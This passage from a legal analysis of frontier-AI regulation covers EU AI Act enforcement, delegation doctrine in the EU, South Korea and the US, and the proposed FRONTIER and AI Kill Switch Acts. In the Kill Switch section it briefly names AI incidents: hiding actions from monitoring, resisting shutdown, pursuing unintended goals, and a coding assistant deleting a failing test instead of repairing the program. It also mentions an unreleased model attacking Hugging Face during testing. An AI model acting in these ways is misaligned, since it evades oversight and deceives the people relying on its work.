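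Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a provider that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It therefore has to explain why its own method is adequate, much like a British employer that departs from an approved code of practice on workplace safety. Following the code also helps a provider facing a fine, because the Commission must take its commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

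The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the word "approved" in Article 55 of the EU AI Act harder to interpret. Article 56 originally let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission found the 2025 code adequate but does not appear to have used that power. The Omnibus removed the power, leaving the Commission to assess codes and publish its view of their adequacy, but Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code. A literal reading would give signatories no advantage over other providers, so a court would probably treat a finding of adequacy as approval.

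If the AI Office considers a code inadequate, the Commission may, but does not have to, replace it with binding common rules. Representatives of the member states must first vote on those rules in a committee. Unlike the proposal to start with broad principles, the Act names who can move from a voluntary code to binding rules.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 started to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

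According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal or recall. Before it can require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk, it must test the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". That phrase is another open-ended standard, and the Commission is the first to interpret it.

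The European Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, whereas Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to some of the most advanced developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

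The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents made the Commission's public statements sharper. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he also said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself. These would reduce its dependence on tests that providers choose.

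According to Arab48 (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the EU had adequate tools against AI systems that escape control and that the Act covered a model's whole life cycle. But Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, while Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development". If a provider's unreleased model attacked another company during testing, the provider could rely on Article 2 and the Commission on Article 55, and a court might have to decide between them.

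The Commission was still reviewing companies' replies in October, and it does not appear to have fined a provider or ordered changes to a model under Article 55 by early December. It may lack the staff to judge many providers' risk tiers in detail. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the budget.

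### Essential choices under Article 290

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets the legislature authorise the Commission to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. The essential elements must stay in the law, and the legislature must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained in 2012 what counts as essential. The Council, which represents the member states, had used a power under an existing law to adopt rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders. The rules let border guards stop and search ships and take those on board to another country. The Court annulled the rules because they involved political choices between conflicting interests, which only the legislature could make, and could seriously affect people's fundamental rights.

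The Commission's delegated powers over general-purpose models look fairly safe under this test. It can update the compute threshold, the criteria for designating models and the documents that providers must prepare. These powers initially last five years, and the Parliament or the Council can revoke them or block an individual delegated act. Changing the threshold from 10^25 could bring in new companies, but under the Act, the purpose of an update is to keep up with the technology.

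A limit on risk would be much more vulnerable to annulment. Suppose the Commission rejected the code and adopted common rules with the 1 in 10,000 limit from the New York example. Those rules would be an implementing act under Article 291 of the treaty, and an implementing act may add detail to a law but not supplement or amend it. The Commission could argue that "mitigate" must mean reducing risk to some level and that it had only specified the level. But, as in New York, the number would be a policy choice that the legislature never made, so the Court might well annul the limit. A common rule on how to document tests would probably survive.

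The same doctrine hardly applies to the code. The experts received no power to bind anyone, and the provider sets its own limit, so there is no delegated act for the Court to annul. Article 290 covers only acts of general application, so it also does not apply when the Commission orders one provider to strengthen its safeguards. The Commission could therefore develop a limit on risk case by case without ever adopting one as a rule. South Korea's constitution applies a stricter test to what a law may leave to the government.

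### Why Meroni matters less for the AI Office

EU law also limits the transfer of power to bodies outside the main institutions. *Meroni* (1958) concerned a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal, which the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had let two private bodies run. An Italian steelmaker challenged a levy based on their calculations, and the Court annulled the decision ordering it to pay. It held that an institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not a wide discretion to make economic policy.

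The Court relaxed this approach in 2014, in a case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency separate from the Commission. The legislature had let ESMA temporarily ban short selling, a way to bet that a price will fall. The United Kingdom, then a member state, argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because ESMA could act only against specified threats to financial markets or stability, had to consult other bodies and was subject to judicial review.

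The Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission, so in law the Commission has delegated nothing to an outside body. *Meroni* and the ESMA ruling would matter if an independent agency enforced Article 55. Such an agency could probably order a recall under clearly defined conditions, but a general power to decide how much catastrophic risk Europeans should accept would be hard to defend.

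The rulings apply more naturally to the experts who drafted the code and to private standards organisations. Even there, the Commission has a good defence, because the code is voluntary and the Commission makes its own assessment of it. The argument would be stronger if the Commission accepted the experts' work without scrutiny and then penalised every provider that departed from it.

### Legal certainty

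The EU principle of legal certainty, which resembles the US requirement of fair notice, requires laws to be clear enough for people to foresee their effects, particularly when a violation can lead to a penalty. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), a consultancy fined for helping to organise cartels argued that it could not have known that competition law covered its role. The Court rejected the argument; how foreseeable a rule must be depends partly on who it applies to, and a professional business can be expected to take legal advice.

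A challenge to Article 55 as a whole would therefore probably fail. The companies it applies to are among the best-advised in the world, the code and the Commission's guidance explain much of what they need to do, and the Commission can fine them only for intentional or negligent violations. Disagreement among lawyers about the details does not matter much. Christoph Winter, for example, who directs the Institute for Law & AI and edits an academic commentary on these parts of the Act, thinks many of the most important provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation.

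Provider B would have a better case if the Commission fined it for setting its limit at 20 points instead of 10. It could argue that neither the Act nor the code contained a number, and that the AI Office had received its framework and raised no objection. A court might annul the fine on those facts while letting the Commission demand stronger safeguards in future. The AI Office's silence would not be enough by itself, because EU courts protect a company's expectations only if an authority has given it precise assurances. Provider B would therefore be wise to ask the AI Office for a written answer before release.

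### Private standards that become part of EU law

Harmonised standards raise a different problem, because private organisations write them and the EU gives them legal effect. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder claimed that faulty stone had caused cracks in a youth centre. Whether the stone was faulty depended partly on a harmonised standard. The Court held that it could interpret the standard because the standard formed part of EU law. The Commission had requested it, supervised its development and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

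Standards organisations usually charge for copies. Two nonprofits asked the Commission for free access to four standards, most of them about toy safety. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled in their favour because people must be able to read the law to know their rights and duties.

Anyone can already read the code for free, so *Public.Resource.Org* adds little for now. *James Elliott* might give the Court a reason to interpret the code, because the Act called for the code and the Commission assessed it. But the code is weaker than a harmonised standard because it creates no presumption of conformity. The two rulings will matter more if standards organisations write harmonised standards for Article 55. A private committee's testing method could then become the easiest way to comply with a public duty, but the Court could interpret the standard and the public would have a strong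 claim to read it.

### Who can go to court

Article 263 of the treaty lets the EU courts review acts that have legal effects, but the case must usually be brought within two months. Member states and the main EU institutions can sue without showing that an act affects them personally. Companies and individuals can challenge a decision addressed to them, but they face much stricter conditions when they challenge a general rule or a decision addressed to someone else.

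| Act | Who could probably challenge it directly |
|---|---|
| A fine or recall order | The provider concerned |
| A change to the compute threshold | Member states, EU institutions and perhaps providers it directly affects |
| Binding common rules | Member states, EU institutions and perhaps providers they directly affect |
| A finding that the code is adequate | Perhaps nobody, if it is only an opinion |
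| The code | Nobody |
| A provider's own risk tiers | Nobody in the EU courts |

If Provider B's limit is too lax and the AI Office does nothing, a member of the public has almost no way to ask the EU courts for a stricter one. The AI Office has opened a complaints channel, but a complaint does not oblige it to act. Someone injured by the model could sue in a national court, which could ask the Court of Justice what Article 55 means, but as with negligence, the answer would come after the harm.

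### Value choices and technical bodies

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) raised this problem before the Act passed. It argued that standards organisations would do much of the real rule-making, although they had little experience with fundamental rights and gave the public few ways to take part. For example, a technical committee that decides how accurate a hiring system must be also decides how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable. The paper was mainly about standards for high-risk systems, but the objection applies to the code too.

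The usual reply is that the legislature made the political decision when it required providers to mitigate systemic risks, and that experts can update the methods faster than legislators can. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* criticises the Act's accountability but finds its democratic authorisation the strongest of the regimes it compares. The code's chairs say their chapter specifies "a way of complying", so a provider that dislikes their choices can propose another. The Commission can also adopt common rules. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an article on hidden policy choices in the code, says European scepticism about self-regulation softened partly because an EU directive combined self-regulation with a regulatory backstop.

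This reply works fairly well for incident deadlines and testing methods. It is less convincing for the level of acceptable risk, because neither the legislature nor the experts chose one. The experts may have been right not to, since they had no mandate to decide how many lives a new model's benefits were worth. But the provider has no such mandate either, and it profits from the release. The AI Office is the only public body that regularly sees providers' limits and can demand changes. It could publish anonymised comparisons of those limits, so the public would at least know whether one company tolerates twice as much risk as another.

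## South Korea's AI Basic Act and the constitutional limit on delegation

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is modelled on the EU AI Act but puts much less detail in the statute. The EU legislature chose a compute threshold for the most capable models, while the Korean legislature left even that number to the government. Article 32, which covers frontier safety, leaves most of its detail to a presidential decree and a ministry notice, and the Korean constitution limits how much a statute may leave to either.

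The National Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024, after a committee had merged 19 bills. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, quotes the chairman of the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee, who wanted to pass the bill first and fix any unfinished parts by amendment.

### What Article 32 settles itself

Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with at least the amount of computing power "prescribed by Presidential Decree". The company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle. It must also set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to AI-related safety accidents, and submit the results of both duties to the Minister of Science and ICT. The minister must publish the specific methods for carrying out these duties.

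A company therefore has to reduce risks as well as describe them, as a provider does under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. But the Korean act doesn't define "risk" or "safety accident", or specify how much risk may remain. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that it gives "scant detail" on the scope of its obligations.

Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* sets out the four-level hierarchy of documents that determines what Article 32 requires.

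| Document | Who adopts it | What it settles under Article 32 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | National Assembly | The duties to manage risk and submit results | Yes |
| Decree | President | The compute threshold and two further conditions | Yes |
| Notice | Minister of Science and ICT | Definitions, methods and reporting deadlines | Yes, once final |
| Guidelines | Ministry of Science and ICT | Examples, forms and ways to estimate computing power | No |

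### The threshold in the final decree

The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, the day before it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). Article 24 of the decree sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, the same number as in California and New York. It also limits Article 32 to systems that meet this threshold, use state-of-the-art AI technology, and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

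According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, an earlier draft set the same number but left any further criteria to a ministry notice. Moving them into the decree made them harder to change, because a minister can issue a notice alone but the cabinet must deliberate on a decree. The government can still amend the decree quickly. In May 2026 the ministry proposed changes to other parts of the decree, which were due to take effect two months later, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

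The two extra conditions narrow the statute, which left only a compute standard to the decree. Article 32 as the legislature wrote it would cover a system trained with 2 × 10^26 operations even if it were built on older techniques, but the decree exempts that system. The conditions also make the rule more like an open-ended standard, since a developer can argue that its model is not state of the art. Developers have no reason to challenge conditions that can only help them, and a member of the public would struggle to show that the exemption violated their own rights.

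Park writes that no Korean model reaches 10^26 operations and that only a few US models probably exceed it. He cites estimates of 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

### A notice still in draft

The decree leaves the details of risk management to the ministry's notice. The ministry released a first draft in September 2025, and the notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, commented on it. According to BSA (2026), the draft defines risk as the possibility and severity of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights. It defines a safety accident as an AI failure that causes such harm or seriously harms public safety.

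A company would have to report an accident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it. It would have seven days from that report to describe its first response, and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage and how it would prevent a repeat. The September 2025 draft had allowed seven days after a serious incident to report it, while California generally allows 15 days.

BSA objects that the draft doesn't define "substantial modification", although a company whose substantial modification brings a system under Article 32 takes on all of the article's duties. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. If the system also meets the decree's other conditions, the second company must assess risks from the original training, which it never saw, while the original developer has no duties under Article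 32. Computing power that did not "substantially contribute" to performance need not be counted, but the draft doesn't define that phrase either.

The ministry published its guidelines on AI safety in January, before the notice they were meant to explain. The guidelines are not binding, but Park calls their obligations broad and ambiguous and wants the ministry to clarify them.

### Small fines, and a year without them

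The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. If a company breaks Article 32, the ministry must first order it to correct or stop the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys. For a large developer, an order to stop would matter far more than the fine.

The ministry rejected calls to suspend the act's duties but promised flexible enforcement and a pause on fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The pause lasts a year from January 2026, during which the ministry will investigate only serious matters, such as deaths or human rights abuses.

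### Article 75 and the foreseeability test

Article 75 of the Korean constitution lets the president issue decrees needed to carry out a statute and decrees on matters that a statute delegates "with the scope specifically defined". The government's manual on drafting legislation explains that, under Article 37(2), the state may restrict people's rights only by statute. A statute that restricted rights but left all the content to a decree would satisfy Article 37(2) in name only.

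The Constitutional Court asks whether anyone reading the statute could foresee the outline of what the decree will contain, though not every detail. Courts also consider the delegating clause together with the rest of the statute, according to Kwon and Seo's *위임입법의 한계와 법령정비기준*, an article on the limits of delegated legislation. This test demands more of the legislature than the US requirement of an intelligible principle, because a statute can give an agency a general goal without letting anyone foresee what the agency will do.

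In case 91Hun-Ka4 (1991), the court struck down part of a law on lotteries and other gambling. The provision set a criminal punishment but left the definition of the crime to a decree, so a reader could not learn from the statute what conduct to avoid.

Earlier that year, in case 90Hun-Ka27, the court had upheld a law that made three years of middle school compulsory "in stages" to be set by decree. The legislature had already decided whether middle school should be compulsory and for how long, which was the main question. The government had to decide where to start and how fast to expand, which depended on its finances. The court explained that a statute may be less specific if the facts it regulates vary widely or change often, and that a statute granting benefits may be less specific than one restricting rights.

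Article 80 of Germany's Basic Law closely resembles Article 75. Under Article 80, a statute that authorises the government to issue regulations must specify the "content, purpose and extent" of that power. The Basic Law's drafters had seen the Nazi government rule by decree under the Enabling Act of 1933. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has also asked whether people can foresee from the statute when the government will use its power and what the regulations might contain. The EU's essential-elements test instead concerns mainly which choices the legislature must make itself.

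### Is the compute threshold foreseeable?

Anyone who read Article 32 in January 2025 could foresee that the decree would set a threshold for computing operations, but not whether it would be 10^23, which would have covered many more companies, or 10^26, which covers no Korean model. A company planning to use 3 × 10^25 operations would have been above the EU's threshold and below California's, and the Korean act did not indicate which one the government would follow.

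Another delegation in the same act gives more guidance. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the definition of "high-impact AI" lists ten areas, such as energy, medical devices and hiring, and lets a decree add others that significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The ten listed areas suggest what kind of area a decree might add, whereas Article 32 contains no examples, range or list of factors for choosing a threshold.

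The government would still have a good defence. The legislature chose what to measure, and the right threshold changes as computing power becomes cheaper and training methods improve. The duties are demanding enough to suggest they were meant for very large systems. The act also enforces them through orders and modest administrative fines, so the court would probably be less strict than it was with the gambling law.

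A developer could respond by citing a 1999 decision on the television licence fee. The law let the public broadcaster set the fee with a minister's approval, and the Constitutional Court held that the National Assembly had to decide the amount or at least take part in the decision. Choosing a number can therefore be a decision for the legislature. But the fee affected almost every household with a television, while the threshold affects a handful of companies and depends on technical facts, so the court would probably uphold the delegation. The legislature could remove most of the doubt by writing a minimum threshold into the act and allowing a decree only to raise it.

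### The content of risk management

The second delegation looks more specific because Article 32 names the steps a company must take. A reader can foresee that the ministry will explain how to identify and assess risks, what records to keep and when to submit them. But this delegation is more open to constitutional challenge than the one for the compute threshold, for two reasons.

One is that the act delegates these details directly to a ministry notice. In a 2004 case about failing financial institutions, the Constitutional Court accepted that a statute may do this, but only for technical or minor matters that the legislature cannot reasonably settle itself. The statute must also define their scope specifically. Some justices have argued that the constitution does not allow delegation to notices at all, because it mentions only decrees and ordinances.

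The other reason is that the notice goes beyond technical details and makes a policy choice about which harms count as risks. A method for estimating computing power or a form for test results would easily pass. BSA points out that the constitution's fundamental rights include equality, privacy, free expression, property and the choice of occupation. A company reading the act might have expected to guard against a biological attack, but not to treat a chatbot's false statement about someone's reputation as a possible safety accident.

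The 24-hour reporting requirement is probably the weakest part of the draft. Article 32 requires companies to respond to accidents and to submit the results of their risk management, but it doesn't mention reporting individual accidents to the ministry. BSA calls the report an additional duty, but it objects to the deadlines and definitions and makes no constitutional argument. The ministry could reply that telling the regulator is part of responding to an accident. A judge might accept this when a model has caused a death, but would find it harder to accept for a minor privacy violation.

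The ministry would have an even weaker legal case if it used the notice to adopt the 1 in 10,000 limit from the New York example, because a developer could not have foreseen that limit from Article 32.

A successful challenge would more likely defeat part of the notice than Article 32 itself. Ordinary courts can refuse to apply a decree or notice that exceeds what the statute allows, but only the Constitutional Court can strike down a statute. The Constitutional Court could uphold Article 32 because the ministry was meant to fill in technical methods. Other courts could then reject anything in the notice that went beyond those methods.

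### Critics on both sides

Korean companies complained about the wording as soon as the act passed. On 31 December 2024 the research institute of the Korea Internet Corporations Association published a paper on the "paradox" that a law meant to promote the industry might hold it back, according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. A legislator proposed delaying the act's duties for three years, but her bill did not win enough support in committee.

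Civil society groups thought the act protected people too little. Park describes a campaign by Minbyun (an association of progressive lawyers) and three other organisations, which wanted the act to ban some uses of AI, as the EU does. The day after the act took effect, they accused the government of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. The National Human Rights Commission opposed delaying the act and asked the ministry to strengthen the draft decree.

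Park's own criticism is that the ministry made important choices itself, using decrees and guidelines to change the logic of the act instead of asking the legislature to amend it. For example, the act requires companies that supply high-impact AI to protect "users". If a developer sells a hiring tool to an employer, the ministry's guidelines treat the employer as the user, so the main duties protect the employer and not the applicants it rejects. Park notes that courts do not have to follow the guidelines. He also thinks the ministry changed much less on frontier safety, where few companies are affected.

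Park is not neutral about the act. He sat on the presidential council that called for amending it and led a group whose draft became a model for the council's proposals. But his disagreement with the ministry over the word "user" shows how much someone can miss by reading only the statute.

The ministry has responded publicly that the act prepares for future risks and does not overregulate. In March 2026 it set up a group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to consider improvements. BSA belongs to the group and expects it to discuss the compute threshold and who should have duties under Article 32. BSA has asked the ministry not to finalise the notice until the group finishes.

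No one appears to have filed a constitutional challenge to the act. The few companies above the threshold have had little reason to do so while fines are on hold and the notice is unfinished, especially since they can seek changes through the review group at much less risk.

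## Federal frontier bills in the United States and the limits on delegation by Congress

The US Supreme Court lets Congress leave far more for officials to decide than the Korean Constitutional Court lets the National Assembly leave to be settled by decree. Several bills before Congress would use that freedom to let a federal official stop a company from releasing, using or even training a frontier model. The bills differ in which official would decide and how much danger that official would have to find.

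Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but President Trump can veto the bills they pass. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring notes bipartisan interest in frontier safety bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

### How much direction Congress must give

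In 1928 the Supreme Court held that Congress may delegate a decision to an official if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow. The Court has found that principle missing in only two cases, both in 1935. One of those cases involved a law that let the president approve codes of "fair competition" for almost any industry.

*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) shows how little direction Congress has to give an agency. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on air pollution that are "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. Some pollutants may do harm at any level above zero, so the agency had to choose how much harm to accept. An appeals court held that Congress had given it no criterion for that choice, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Antonin Scalia read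 "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor weaker than necessary, and wrote that the Court had never required a statute to specify how much of a harm is too much.

Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had required sex offenders to register, but let the attorney general decide whether the duty applied to about half a million people convicted before the law passed. Five justices upheld the law. Four of them read it as requiring the attorney general to register earlier offenders as soon as feasible. The fifth, Samuel Alito, was willing to reconsider the Court's approach to delegation in a later case.

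Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. He argued that Congress must make the policy decisions itself when it regulates private conduct. It could still:

- let an official fill in the details
- make a rule apply only if an official finds certain facts
- give the executive or the courts work that the Constitution already assigns to them

On this view, Congress could order a halt to any model that meets a stated description and let an official find out which models meet it, but it could not tell the official to stop whichever models seem too dangerous.

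### The telephone subsidy case

The Court returned to the question in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A 1996 law requires telecommunications companies to fund subsidies for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals, but it doesn't set a rate or a cap. Each quarter a private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates what the subsidies will cost. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then uses the estimate to set the percentage of revenue that companies must pay.

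The conservative advocacy group Consumers' Research and other challengers argued that Congress had given its taxing power to the commission, which had given it to a private company. The Fifth Circuit ruled that the two transfers together violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3.

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency should pursue and the boundaries of its power. The law required contributions to be "sufficient" for the subsidies, which ruled out collecting too little or too much. It also described who should benefit and how to choose the services to subsidize. The challengers argued that the law needed a numerical limit because the contributions worked like a tax. Kagan replied that Congress could satisfy that requirement with a cap too high to restrain anyone.

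She found the private company's role lawful because the commission appoints its board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates, so the company only advises the commission, which makes the decisions. She also found that combining two lawful arrangements could not make them unlawful. This reasoning would help defend a federal law that used private auditors, as long as a public official kept the final decision.

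Gorsuch dissented again, this time with Thomas and Alito. Roberts, who had supported Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, joined Kagan's opinion. Kagan left room for a stricter approach in some cases, because an agency needs more guidance when its decisions affect the whole economy than when it settles a narrow technical point.

### Powers that Congress must grant clearly

The major questions doctrine restricts agencies more often than the nondelegation doctrine does. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a 2015 EPA plan to move electricity generation from coal to gas and renewable energy. The EPA had based the plan on its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Court held by six votes to three that a power of such economic and political importance needed "clear congressional authorization". It found that this phrase did not provide it, though Congress could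 have given the EPA that power in plainer words.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference. Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay for the federal observers on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but did not make clear who had to pay them. Lower courts had accepted the agency's interpretation as reasonable. The Supreme Court held that judges must find the best reading of an ambiguous statute themselves.

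Roberts added that the best reading of a law may be that Congress gave the agency discretion, for example by granting it a power with a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then decides the limits of that discretion and whether the agency used it sensibly. If a law authorised the Secretary of Commerce to require "appropriate" safeguards for frontier models, a judge should not replace the safeguards the secretary chose with different ones. If the law only told developers to use appropriate safeguards, the secretary's opinion of what that meant would have no special force.

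The Court's main 2026 ruling on these questions reinforced the demand that Congress grant powers clearly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held by six votes to three that a 1977 emergency law, which lets the president "regulate" imports, did not let him impose tariffs. Roberts and two other justices relied on the major questions doctrine and refused to exempt emergency laws from it. The other three in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case. The decision did not change the intelligible principle test, but it suggests that a loosely worded emergency power may not be a sufficient basis for controlling frontier AI.

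### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The sponsors' text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, but only after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

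The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for deaths and damage, but it also counts help with a cyber weapon. Both require the risk to be "foreseeable and material".

The word "imminent", which seems to be the main restraint on the secretary, may be a weak one, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This requires the risk, rather than the harm, to be present or impending. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to cause a disaster in the next five years. The disaster may be years away, but the risk exists today, so the secretary could argue that it meets the definition if it is also foreseeable and material. A judge might still give some weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", though courts usually follow a statute's own definitions.

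The secretary could begin with a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The developer could apply for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have to decide the application within 30 days of receiving it.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer applies for a hearing on 11 March. The secretary must rule by 10 April and can then issue a final order. Without a final order, the provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days. A final order issued on 10 April would last until 9 July. The secretary could renew it any number of times, for 90 days each, but every renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

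A final order needs written reasons, and also a technical assessment if the secretary has published methods for judging such risks. The bill does not require the secretary to publish any. The federal district court in Washington could set aside a final order if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections to the law itself. In the example, a developer that thought the secretary had the facts wrong would have to wait 40 days before a court could hear that objection.

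The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would therefore rule out some uses of the executive's existing powers.

### What counts as enough risk reduction

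The FRONTIER Act goes further than most of the laws discussed so far in defining how much risk is acceptable. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation. The organisation would assess whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the Act defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. The assessment would have to consider the probability and size of both.

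This definition settles a question that the EU and New York left open, but it could favor developers. The FRONTIER Act compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so a very useful model could pass even if its developer skipped cheap precautions. Suppose a model promises $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A verifier that compares expected values would weigh $20 billion in benefits against $1 billion in expected damage and find the risk acceptable. It could do so even if the developer had refused to spend $10 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk. The Hand formula would require the safeguard, because it would avoid $500 million in expected damage.

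The verifier would report at least every six months and could recommend corrections. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). In other cases, the July text does not clearly give anyone the power to make the developer follow the recommendations. The developer would have to describe its response, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether it was adequate. The penalties cover missing reports, refused access and false statements, but not failure to make the recommended corrections.

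Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November that would close this gap by letting officials order corrections where a developer had not adequately reduced its risks, without first finding that a catastrophe was imminent. The revision would also preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July text, by contrast, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

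Only a section-by-section summary of the revision exists, so its operative words are not settled. "Adequately" could be judged by the July definition, by standards that an agency writes, or by an official's own judgement. Each would give the official a very different amount of power.

### Homeland Security's kill switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the power as covering systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm.

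The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires the secretary to determine that a "covered incident has occurred", so a dangerous capability alone is not enough. The secretary could then order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, including a complete shutdown.

The list of incidents is broad. It includes unintended system conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes hiding an action from a monitoring system, resisting a lawful shutdown instruction, or pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, even if no harm results. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program arguably pursues an unintended goal. The bill would let the secretary intervene, but the response must be proportionate, so the secretary could not reasonably shut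 down a whole service over one deleted test.

The bill also excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The event that prompted the bill might therefore not trigger its main power. The FRONTIER Act does not have this gap because it covers development and internal use.

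A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The order would stay in force in the meantime unless the secretary or the court suspended it. It would have no expiry date, so it could keep a system offline indefinitely even if no official reviewed it again. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require a new finding every 90 days. The maximum penalty for defying an order would be $20 million a day.

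### Anthropic's draft and the judge

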